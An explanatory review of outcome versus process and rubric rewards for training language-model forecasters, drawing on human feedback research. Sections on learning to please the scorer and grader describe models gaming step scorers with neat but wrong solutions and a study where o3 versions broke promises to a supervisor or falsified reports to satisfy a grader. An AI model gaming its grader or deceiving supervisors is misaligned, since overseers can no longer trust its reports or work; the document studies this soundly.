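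In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for human step labels on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They collected 800,000 labels, and their system solved 78% of a sample of test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that step labels improved performance by about 8% compared with outcome labels. The benefit may have been clearer than in the earlier experiment because the problems were harder and there were far more labels.

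In 2025 DeepSeek showed with R1 that a model could become very good at mathematics and programming mainly through rewards for correct final answers. Its researchers had tried process reward models and dropped them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct, and they worried that the model being trained would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

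### When outcomes contain enough information

DeepSeek's success fits a theoretical result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025). Suppose each step earns a hidden reward and the learner sees only the total. A regression can estimate the reward for each step from many such totals. Similarly, someone with many shopping bills that list the items but not their prices can often work out the prices from the totals, because different baskets contain different items.

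Jia and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error in estimating how well a new strategy would perform is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures how well the records cover the new strategy. If the strategy takes some action in some situation ten times as often as the recorded attempts did, $C$ is at least 10.

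Learning from step rewards also depends on this kind of coverage, so although learning from totals alone may require more data, the extra amount grows only as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that if models learn worse from outcomes, the cause is probably the training method rather than a lack of information.

The proof requires several assumptions:

- The learner works from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Jia and colleagues leave open the case where it collects new attempts as it learns.
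- The true reward function is one of those under consideration.
- The step rewards add up to the total and involve no chance, although the situation that follows an action can be random.
- The current situation contains everything that matters for what happens next.

A language model's text meets the last condition only if the "situation" includes everything it has written so far. Different solutions then almost never share a situation, and $C$ can become very large. Suppose the recorded attempts chose evenly between two options at each of 20 steps, and the new strategy always chooses the first. Because each situation includes all earlier choices, $C$ is 2²⁰, or about a million. It would be 2 if earlier choices did not affect later situations. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss training on individual pieces of text. Because $C$ can be so large, their theorem is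 weak evidence that feedback on outcomes alone is enough for language models.

They also show that labels from continuations can mislead a model if developers use them directly as rewards. Suppose a safe method always earns 0.8 of the marks, while a harder method earns full marks if its second step is right and none otherwise. The model chooses each method half the time, and when it chooses the harder one, it gets the second step right half the time.

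| Solution | Expected marks after each step | Sum | Change at each step | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe method | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.15, 0 | +0.15 |
| Hard method, done correctly | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | −0.15, +0.5 | +0.35 |

The model can expect 0.65 marks before it starts, and the first change is measured from that baseline. Rewarding the expected marks favours the safe method, even though the hard method earns more when done correctly. Rewarding the changes in expected marks favours the better solution, and Jia and colleagues prove that this works in general.

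### Step scores for data analysis

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, studied models that analyse data by writing and running code. Existing process reward models often missed mistakes that produced no error message. In one case, the code ran and the model's output described a risk zone as drawn on a map, but the zone wasn't there. The reward models also penalised useful exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error and then looking up the right name.

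DataPRM is a scorer that can run code to check a reasoning step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for a mistake the model can recover from and 0 for one it can't. A judging model supplied the training labels, and in a check of 100 labels it agreed with human experts 86% of the time.

A large model then attempted each task 16 times, and different methods chose among the attempts:

| Method of choosing | DABStep | ScienceAgentBench |
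|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 38.0% | 23.1% |
| The large model's own scores | 39.8% | 24.4% |
| Scorer for mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 29.1% | 20.5% |
| DataPRM, 4 billion parameters | 40.9% | 25.6% |

DataPRM's lead is small. It succeeded on 20 of ScienceAgentBench's 78 tasks, compared with 18 for majority vote. The mathematics scorer's poor result is more striking because it shows that a scorer can do worse than a simple vote when the task changes.

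Qiu and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward that gave equal weight to the outcome and the average step score. The model scored 78.7% on one data analysis test and 64.8% on another, and beat a model trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only model stopped improving after about 200 training steps as its answers became less varied. These results suggest that step scores can help when combined with outcome rewards, but they don't show that step scores can replace outcome rewards.

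### Learning to please the scorer

A model trained to earn high step scores may find ways to do so without solving more problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tries to limit this by relying on final answers whenever some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, and using a process reward model's step scores when every attempt fails. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, so final answers provide no training signal if all of them fail. This happened on 45.6% of MATH problems for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

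The researchers compared this with ordinary GRPO and with a reward based only on the product of the step scores. These are average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

VeriGate beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but those figures average the relative gains on each test, and a relative gain can be large when the starting score is low. About two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single test. Another outcome-only method, Dr. GRPO, scored 26.6% with the smaller model, so a large part of the improvement was possible without step scores.

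The damage from relying on step scores alone is clearer. On a set of hard problems, the model trained that way averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training but only 0.03 from a different scorer. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models answered correctly less than 2% of the time. The model trained on step scores alone had learned to write long, neatly numbered solutions that the training scorer rated highly even when they were wrong.

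### Scores that are too high

Even if nobody trains a model against the scorer, its scores can be systematically too high. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two causes. If $r$ is the score for a step, $q_1$ is the chance that the model used for labelling would finish correctly from there, and $q_2$ is the same chance for the model now using the scorer, then

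$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

A step's score can differ from a model's actual chance of finishing correctly because the scorer makes errors or because it is used with a different model from the one its scores were based on. If a strong model finishes correctly in 6 of 8 continuations from a step and a weaker one in only 3 of 8, a score of 0.75 is accurate for the strong model but twice as high as it should be for the weaker one.

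Qiao and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with images. When the model was the one that had produced the labels, the scorer's errors were centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem, but they were much larger for a set of geometry problems left out of training. With a weaker model, scores were too high on average even for familiar problems, and the bias was greater for unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar problems may have increased both the scorer's own error and the gap between the models, so the extra bias can't be attributed to either cause alone.

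Their remedy is to train several scorers and give more weight to those that seem reliable for the step being scored and to those that give lower scores. In their experiments, this made the scores more accurate and helped to choose among answers.

### Steps towards an uncertain event

None of these experiments rewarded models on random outcomes. The mathematics problems had fixed answers, and Qiu and colleagues left out tasks that involved prediction. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on process reward models still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is correct. That paper extends process reward models to models that search for documents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when a model acts as an agent, it is less clear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes.

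When a step in a forecast is scored by the results of the model's continuations from it, the score depends on the luck of the event. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. After a careful step of research, the model's continuations forecast 0.7, and after a careless one they forecast 0.4. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.49 for the careful step and only 0.16 for the careless one. Running 800 continuations instead of eight would not help, because they would all be scored against the same outcome. Someone who understands the subject could recognise the careful step without waiting for the outcome, but the reward would then be only as good as that person's judgment.

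## Rewarding the way a forecast is made

An outcome reward gives a careful forecast and a guess the same score if they state the same probability, so some developers reward the research itself. They give a grader, usually another language model, a *rubric*, which is a list of written criteria for good work. The grader can score a forecast as soon as the forecaster finishes, even if the event is months away.

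### From criteria to a reward

The simplest rubric reward is a weighted sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes it as

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the response, $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the response's score on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training with checklists of this kind clearly beat training with a single overall rating.

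Suppose a model makes two attempts to forecast whether a company will launch a new rocket by the end of June, and both end at 30%. In attempt A, the model finds that the company met 4 of its last 12 launch dates and starts at 33%. It lowers the forecast to 25% on learning that the regulator hasn't issued a licence, then raises it to 30% after reading a news report of a successful engine test, but doesn't trace the report to a source. In attempt B, the model starts at 80% because the company's founder sounds confident. It then reads three articles about a delay and lowers the forecast to 30%, without noticing that all three repeat one anonymous post.

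| Criterion (0 to 2 points each) | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from how often similar events have happened | 2 | 0 |
| Searches for facts that could change the forecast | 2 | 1 |
| Checks sources and counts repeated reports only once | 1 | 0 |
| Changes the probability in proportion to new evidence | 2 | 0 |
| Gives a final probability consistent with its own account of the evidence | 2 | 2 |
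| Total out of 10 | 9 | 3 |

Both attempts receive a Brier penalty of 0.49 if the rocket launches and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the developers take a fifth of each rubric score, written as 0.9 for attempt A and 0.3 for attempt B, and subtract the penalty, A gets −0.31 after a launch and B gets −0.43.

Adding the two rewards is safe only if the rubric score doesn't depend on which probability the model states. *AlphaBet* shows that its extra reward for correct formatting leaves the best forecast unchanged, but a rubric score may change it. Suppose the grader finds bold predictions more convincing, and the rubric part of the reward rises by 0.02 for every 10 percentage points the model adds to its forecast. The model then earns the highest average reward by forecasting 10 points too high.

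A total score also doesn't show which criteria a response failed. A response that ignores base rates and one that invents a source might both lose two points. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates quality from the whole pattern of passes and failures, much as examiners can give more weight to questions that separate strong students from weak ones. In tests that included medical and scientific questions, this method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO.

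### A forecaster trained without outcomes

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, a 2026 paper by Jingyi Chai and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applies rubric rewards to forecasting. The researchers looked for errors in 150 research records on 30 open Polymarket questions. Records with errors led to the right prediction about as often as records without them. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal faulty reasoning. But if the errors didn't reduce accuracy, correcting them wouldn't improve the forecasts. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a moderate effect on accuracy.

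They trained Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model that could search the web and read pages, and gave it a notebook. When the model finishes a line of research, it writes down its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence, its past searches and which questions remain open. The program then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from only the question and the notebook. This divides a long record into stages, which the grader scores separately.

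The grader, a model called GLM-5.2, applies three criteria in each of five areas:

- **Search:** whether the model looks for information that could change the forecast, and stops when the results become repetitive.
- **Evidence:** whether sources are reliable, current and independent of one another.
- **Inference:** whether the model separates facts from assumptions and considers competing scenarios.
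- **Probability:** whether the number has a defensible basis, such as a base rate or a market price, and changes in proportion to the evidence.
- **History:** whether the notebook records the evidence accurately, including conflicts.

Each criterion earns 0, 1 or 2 points, and the reward is the total divided by the 30 available points, so a stage with 25 points earns 0.83. But if the grader finds a serious violation, such as an invented fact or a forecast for the wrong date, the reward is −1 regardless of the other scores. The grader never sees the outcome. Under its instructions, it must not make its own forecast or reward length or the number of searches, and it may give full marks for an unchanged probability when nothing relevant has turned up.

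The model first learned to use the notebook by imitating 4,730 stages of research from records on 1,646 questions. GLM-5.2 had screened these records for problems such as invented facts, and the researchers kept good records even if the forecast was wrong. The model then trained with rubric rewards on 680 questions about events that hadn't happened yet, so it couldn't look up the answers. One version used GRPO, and the other used PPO, an older method in which a second model estimates the expected reward.

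The researchers tested the models on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, and on 126 Polymarket questions.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench, Brier score | Polymarket, Brier score | Polymarket, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 | 69.8% |
| With notebook, untrained | | 0.193 | 71.4% |
| With notebook, after imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 | 77.8% |
| After rubric rewards, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 77.0% |
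| After rubric rewards, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 77.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.175 | 0.172 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 | 69.8% |
| Market prices | | 0.134 | 81.8% |

The PPO version beat much larger models on both tests, but the rubric rewards were only part of the reason. On the Polymarket questions, its Brier score improved by 0.074, of which 0.028 came with the notebook, 0.031 with imitation and 0.015 with rubric rewards. A gain of 0.015 on 126 questions could easily be luck. On ForecastBench, rubric rewards account for 0.041 of the 0.047 improvement, which is much stronger evidence that they help. On the easiest level of a third test, FutureX, the model was right 81.1% of the time both before and after rubric training with PPO.

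Chai and colleagues also tried the rubric without the notebook, giving one reward for the entire record. With PPO, the ForecastBench score barely changed, from 0.198 to 0.197, and the share of correct Polymarket predictions fell from 69.8% to 65.1%. With GRPO, they improved to 0.179 and 73.8%. The researchers attribute the better results with the notebook to more detailed feedback. But the models without a notebook also skipped the imitation stage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of detailed feedback from that of imitation. PPO did better with the notebook and GRPO did better without it, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the training method as well as the rubric.

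Calibration seems to have improved too. The untrained model was more than 80% confident on 42% of the Polymarket questions, but right on only 77% of those. After rubric training with PPO, the model was more than 90% confident on 26 questions and right on all of them. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time would get all 26 right about a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with good calibration but doesn't prove it. More research didn't always help. On ForecastBench, the GRPO version's average confidence rose from 70% to 75% between its first and last notebook entries, while its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

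Some of the gain may come from copying the market. The models could look up Polymarket prices, and a market price counts as a basis for a forecast under the rubric. One question was whether anyone would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. The GRPO version's first estimate was 4%, because the word is uncommon. It raised the estimate to 95% after it found that a central character was half-leprechaun and that the market price was high. Someone did say the word, and the forecast was sensible, but it relied partly on the traders' judgment.

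The largest gap in the evidence is that Chai and colleagues did not train a version of their model on outcomes. Their results show that a rubric can improve forecasts, but not that it works better than the Brier score. Comparing their figures with those of outcome-trained forecasters wouldn't settle this, because the models, questions and tools all differ. Now that the 680 training questions have resolved, researchers could train the same model on the outcomes, as long as it couldn't search for the answers.

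The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect less noise from a rubric. Suppose the score for each stage equalled the change in the expected final reward during that stage. Chai and colleagues prove that such scores would push the model in the same direction on average as the final reward, but with less variation, because they exclude the luck of everything that happens afterwards. Even inaccurate scores can be a better signal than the final reward if their errors are small compared with that luck. But the paper's rubric awards points for good practice and doesn't estimate this change, so the proof doesn't cover the rewards they used.

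### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write the criteria from their knowledge of forecasting, but their mistakes then become part of the reward. If they overvalue official statements, for example, the model will learn to overvalue them too, and no outcome will correct it. FinanceHarness, which Chai and colleagues cite, uses expert-designed rubrics to evaluate financial research.

The company UniPat AI took another approach for its forecasting model, EchoZ. Language models propose criteria, and a grader uses them to score the reasoning of several forecasting models. A program then compares the resulting ranking with the models' ranking on real events. Machine Heart's *Echo* describes how the program keeps revising each subject's criteria separately to bring the two rankings closer together. According to UniPat AI (2026), the best rubric for politics has 20 criteria, including whether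 the forecaster treats the absence of news as evidence and whether it distinguishes what politicians post from what they do.

UniPat presents this as a way to evaluate reasoning without waiting for outcomes. Each training question can be scored before its outcome is known, but the criteria depend on earlier outcomes. Pooling many results removes much of the luck, but the search can still find criteria that match the ranking by chance. UniPat's public leaderboard has 12 models. With a ranking that short, a search through 1,000 worthless rubrics would typically find one with a correlation of about 0.8. The chosen criteria therefore need testing on models and questions that were not used in the search.

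A real correlation can also mislead. Stronger models tend to write clearer reports and make better forecasts, so the rubric could end up rewarding clear writing. But training a weak model to write clearly wouldn't make its forecasts more accurate.

EchoZ's results don't show whether its criteria avoid these problems. EchoZ led UniPat's own leaderboard with an Elo rating of 1034.2, against 1032.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Elo ratings are computed from head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale that lead means winning 50.3% of them. Machine Heart reports that EchoZ had a better Brier score than Polymarket traders on 63.2% of politics questions. But an overconfident forecaster can win most comparisons and still have a worse average score, as happens with a forecast of 100% for an event that has a 70% chance. Neither account compares EchoZ with a version trained on outcomes.

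Sensible criteria may also be only weakly related to accuracy. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) scored six models' forecasts separately for the outcome, the evidence and the reasoning. Once each outcome was known, an AI system listed the relevant sources and the events that had mattered most. When models could search, 63.7% of the sources behind correct forecasts were on the list, compared with 61.5% for incorrect ones. When they also had to draw a graph of causes and effects, the gap widened to 62.6% against 48.0%. But drawing the graph did not improve the models' accuracy, which was 64.4% with it and 68.8% without it.

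Chance decides whether many individual forecasts turn out right, so even a perfect measure of reasoning would only partly separate right answers from wrong ones. Human reviewers also accepted only 68% of the 492 listed events they checked, and rejected 23% for errors such as a wrong date. Still, Chi and colleagues found that models often failed to turn good evidence into a good probability, which a rubric that mainly rewards research would miss.

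### Learning to please the grader

The main objection to rubric rewards is that a model may learn how to impress the grader instead of how to forecast. In Attempt B, the model could raise its score by choosing 30% first and then looking for a base rate close to it. Rewarding visible reasoning can also make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise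 a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader far more closely, and the same pattern appeared when models were deciding whether to falsify a report. In a separate experiment on coding style, training another model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

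None of these tasks involved forecasting or rubrics, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause of the tendency, so outcome rewards don't prevent it. But the damage depends on what the grader measures. A model that optimizes only for its score just has to look careful when a language model applies a rubric, but it has to forecast well when real events determine the reward, unless it can find the answer or influence the event.

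The problem is hard to detect because a model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves identically to one that optimizes for doing the job whenever the grader rewards good work. For the same reason, Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wider variety of training tasks will remove the problem. They report that another proposed remedy, *inoculation prompting*, helps only partly. It changes the training instructions so that the rewarded behaviour is closer to what the developers asked for.

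Chai and colleagues' penalty for invented facts is a more direct defence, but the grader sees only the current stage and has to accept the notebook from earlier stages as valid. If it misses an invented fact when the model first writes it down, later stages can rely on that fact without penalty. The models' responses also became 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO, although the grader had instructions not to reward length. The extra text could be useful reasoning, or it could just be text that the grader tends to score highly.

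Developers can use real outcomes to check whether rising rubric scores reflect better forecasting. If rubric scores keep rising during training while Brier scores on newly settled questions stop improving, the model is probably just learning what the grader rewards. This check takes far fewer outcomes than training on them would, but with only a few dozen questions it could easily miss a small decline. Developers can also keep outcomes in the reward. Lee and colleagues recommend extra rewards alongside the outcome because a model can do well on yes/no questions without reasoning properly. With both rewards, a lucky guess no longer earns as much as a careful forecast, and a careful-looking report still loses marks when its probabilities are poor.

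## How far the findings on people apply to trained models

Researchers have published hundreds of studies of feedback on people, but very few comparisons of outcome and process rewards for models that forecast partly random events. It is therefore tempting to borrow from the research on people:

1. People learn poorly from outcomes alone.
2. They learn better from feedback about how the cues relate to the outcome.
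3. Process rewards resemble that feedback.
4. So developers should use process rewards to train models on uncertain tasks.

People learn poorly from outcomes in hard tasks, such as those with sine curves, but Peterson's participants learned three straight-line relations nearly as well as possible. Task information helps people use cues better, but cognitive information showed no reliable benefit. The weakest part of the argument for applying these findings to trained models is the claim that process rewards resemble task information. The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that models struggle to learn from outcomes for the same reasons people do.

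### Information and grades

With task information, a student in the job-screening task can read that the interview has no weight and ignore it from the next applicant onwards. A process reward would only grade the student's use of the cues, for example as 6 out of 10. The student would then have to try different approaches and compare the marks to find out which cue was the problem.

Process rewards have more in common with process accountability than with what Karelaia and Hogarth call "process feedback", although the terms are easy to confuse. They use the term for cognitive information, which describes how judges weighted the cues without grading their judgment process. This kind of feedback did not reliably help people. Process accountability led to less accurate forecasts than outcome accountability in the ten-month tournament.

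| Feedback to people | Nearest counterpart in training | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Outcome reward | People see the true answer. A model trained by reward gets only a score for its own answer. |
| Task information | Cue relations stated in a prompt or training text; worked explanations | A model can repeat the stated relations correctly and still not use them. |
| Cognitive information | A report of the cue weights implied by the model's answers | Developers can calculate this, but ordinary reward training does not use it. |
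| Functional validity information | Average reward or test score | Developers read these figures, but the model normally does not. |
| Hearing which rules one broke | Written critique | The critic is often another model, which may be wrong. |
| Process accountability | Process reward, including rubric reward | People know the standard and can plan how to meet it. Training just makes higher-scoring text more likely. |

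A written critique can also contain task information, but only if it states a fact about the task, such as "the interview doesn't predict who stays", rather than just a criticism such as "weak use of evidence".

### One task with four signals

Suppose a model forecasts whether new employees will stay for a year. It has three cues, each good or poor: experience, a test and an interview. The true chance of staying is 20%, plus 30 percentage points for good experience and 30 for a good test. The interview makes no difference, but the model adds 20 points for a good one. For someone with good experience, a poor test and a good interview, it forecasts 70% when the true chance is 50%. Developers could try to correct this with any of four signals:

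| Signal | What it reveals | What happens if its source is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Very little from one case. If the employee stays, the penalty is 0.09 for the mistaken 70% and 0.25 for the correct 50%. | If the firm records transfers as departures, the model learns to predict the faulty record. |
| An estimated probability of 50% | The forecast is 20 points off, but not which cue is responsible. | If the estimate comes from managers who also overrate interviews, it may be 70%, and the mistake gets a perfect score. |
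| Stated weights of 30, 30 and 0 | The correct weights for every applicant. | If the stated weights are 30, 30 and 20, a model that uses them is 20 points too high whenever the interview is good. |
| A rubric on cue use | How well the reasoning meets the grader's criteria. | If the rubric gives marks for taking the interview seriously, the model loses marks for correctly ignoring it. |

The standard test from the earlier hiring example would need about 190 outcomes to distinguish an interview that adds nothing from one that adds 20 points. If an ideal learner knew that the effects simply add up, it could calculate all three weights from accurate probabilities for four suitably different applicants. If it were told the weights, it would need no cases.

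The value of the rubric depends on its criteria. The criterion "Gives no weight to the interview" contains the same fact about the interview as the stated weights, but the model can learn that fact from its scores only if some of its attempts happen to ignore the interview. The model could also write that it is ignoring the interview and still forecast 70%.

Accurate outcomes can eventually expose a mistake in the managers' estimates, weights or criteria. A developer who trains only on those three signals has no such check.

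### How the learners differ

A language model can learn in two ways. Training changes its parameters. The model can also learn from information in its prompt, such as earlier cases and their outcomes, without changing its parameters. The findings on people may apply to only one of these kinds of learning.

Brehmer's explanation for poor human learning is that people drop a good rule when it produces a miss. This does not fit model training well, because one surprising outcome changes the parameters only slightly and later outcomes can reverse the change. Training can also draw on far more cases than the hundred or so that people usually get. However, Levy's coin-flip experiments suggest that noise can still do harm.

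Models don't always need more cases than people do. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with randomly assigned weights for five features of options such as flats or holidays. The models saw 50 choices per person but never the weights. The weights implied by the models' later choices correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the correct ones. This was an easy case, because the choices had no random element and the models imitated correct answers instead of learning from rewards.

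The models' reports of how much weight they gave each feature correlated about 0.5 with the weights they actually used. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. So a model can partly describe its own cue weights, as people can, but that doesn't mean a report of those weights would improve its judgments.

Like people, models can also give different forecasts for the same case and learn the wrong lesson from missing or biased outcomes. Prior knowledge can mislead models much as false cue names misled people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) had six models report the colour of objects in altered images. When an object had a usual colour, naming it made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown.

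### Language models in cue-learning tasks

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models a task much like those used with people. A simulated traveller had hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller chose. The researchers tested the model on new sets of flights.

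Most of the eight models they tested barely improved after the first round, and 30 rounds instead of five did not help much. The researchers then trained three of the smaller models in two ways. Some copies imitated an assistant that always knew the correct answer. Others imitated a Bayesian program that started with no knowledge of the traveller and updated its beliefs after each choice. These are the results for one of the models, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, where guessing would give 33%:

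| Learner | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 37% | 37% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma, trained on the program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| The Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

The model learned more from the program's early guesses than from the correct answers, even though those guesses were often wrong. A correct answer in the first round depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, while the program's guess shows what a learner should conclude from the evidence so far. The advantage also held for hotel recommendations, where Gemma scored 66% after training on the guesses and 53% after training on the answers.

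This result supports giving models better targets than raw answers, much as an accurate probability is a better target than the outcome of a single event. It isn't evidence for process rewards, because nobody graded the models' reasoning. The method also requires a program that can calculate the right response to the evidence, and such a program can rarely be written for real events.

A model can also contain information that its choices don't fully reflect. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) estimated the trained models' beliefs about the traveller from their internal activity, then applied a formula to those beliefs to choose flights. This raised agreement with the Bayesian program from 69% to 78% for the model trained on correct answers, but only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on the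 program's guesses. Hammond's group would have said the first model had more knowledge than cognitive control.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applied the lens model to language models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models' internal activity contained enough information to separate the two kinds of text well, but their answers did not reflect it and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training data improved its answers on newspaper and textbook passages, but reversed its answers on chat messages. So even accurate feedback can teach a model to use cues in a way that fails on other kinds of text.

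Task information in a prompt can go unused too. In an experiment in *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), two sources disagreed. One had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped their records to see whether the model changed sides. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol also identified the better source and changed sides every time. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct, but if a 4-in-8 record is no better than chance and all else is equal, the model should side with the better source.

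In two other models, restating the facts about each source raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 percentage points in one and from 5 to 14 in the other. Adding a rule for weighing the evidence raised it to about 65 points in both. A smaller model hardly responded to the records whatever the prompt contained. Telling a model how to use the cues can work very well, but developers have to check that it works for their model.

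Outcomes in the prompt can also override a stated relation. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that examples of a biased coin's results influenced models more than an explicit statement of the bias. Outcomes also drew people away from the right rule when they knew it. However, relying on outcomes is sensible if there are many of them and the stated relation could be wrong.

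Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, compared people and models directly in a game with four buttons. One button gave a red light 90% of the time and the others 50%, and players pressed buttons for up to 15 rounds before naming the odd one out. The best possible strategy succeeds in 68% of games. People and the best model each succeeded in about 61%. With long reasoning, several models drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press.

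### Written feedback and numerical rewards

If people benefit more from information than from grades, developers might do better to give models feedback in words. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that a numerical reward captures far less information than a written critique and that models can learn from the text itself. For example, a reviewer can write that three news articles repeat the same anonymous post, which a score of 0.3 can't convey.

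*Critique-GRPO* (2025) found that models trained by numerical reward could solve some problems they had failed in all four attempts once they read a critique. This happened with all three types of critique tested: one evaluated the solution step by step, one included the correct final answer, and one only marked the solution right or wrong. The right-or-wrong critique contained no more information than a numerical reward, so extra information can't explain all of the benefit. Some of the benefit may have come from the chance to try again after learning that the first answer was wrong.

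*LANPO* (2025) combines numerical rewards with written summaries of a model's past attempts. It identifies two dangers in adding written feedback to training, which it calls information leakage and behaviour collapse. Leakage can let a model copy the answer from the feedback without learning to solve the problem.

These experiments concerned reasoning problems, where a critic can usually tell what went wrong. When outcomes are random, a written lesson can turn bad luck into a rule. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck* with 11 models and 256 imaginary tasks. Each task offered two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80% to 93% and the other with a rate of 50% to 70%. The model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, then wrote a lesson for next time. A new session of the same model saw the lesson and the full record and chose a tool.

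| Note in the new session | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Lesson from the chance failure | 11.6% |
| Same, but the writer had to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| Same, but the writer could recommend no change | 3.1% |

This resembles people's habit of dropping a good rule after a miss, although most of the models' choices were still correct. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, switching tools could be reasonable, since a recent failure might indicate a fault. The lessons clearly misled six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but had little effect on the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

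Written notes can still help a model learn from a series of outcomes. Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, studied tasks in which a learner must work out which of several experts to trust. They found that notes carried from round to round could help language models adapt. A small model they trained to carry a set of numbers instead did even better. An ideal record for this task is a running count of each expert's correct predictions, so one lucky result changes it very little.

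### The case for and against the argument

The best reason to apply the human findings to models is that both learn equally little from a single yes/no outcome. When outcomes are few or years away, a grader who understands the subject can supply knowledge that the outcomes don't. A grade is less informative than written feedback, but training can compare thousands of graded attempts, so a model might learn from grades what a person would need to read. Chai and colleagues' forecaster improved with rubric rewards and no outcomes. Guiomar and colleagues' results suggest that models have more to learn about choosing evidence, and a rubric can reward good choices directly.

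But the people who benefited from task information usually received correct weights. Nobody knows the correct weights for elections or wars, so a grader's criteria are partly guesses about what good forecasting looks like. Models can also learn well without a grader when outcomes are plentiful, as those trained on about 10,000 events did. In theory, outcomes can also contain enough information to evaluate individual steps, but only under strict conditions.

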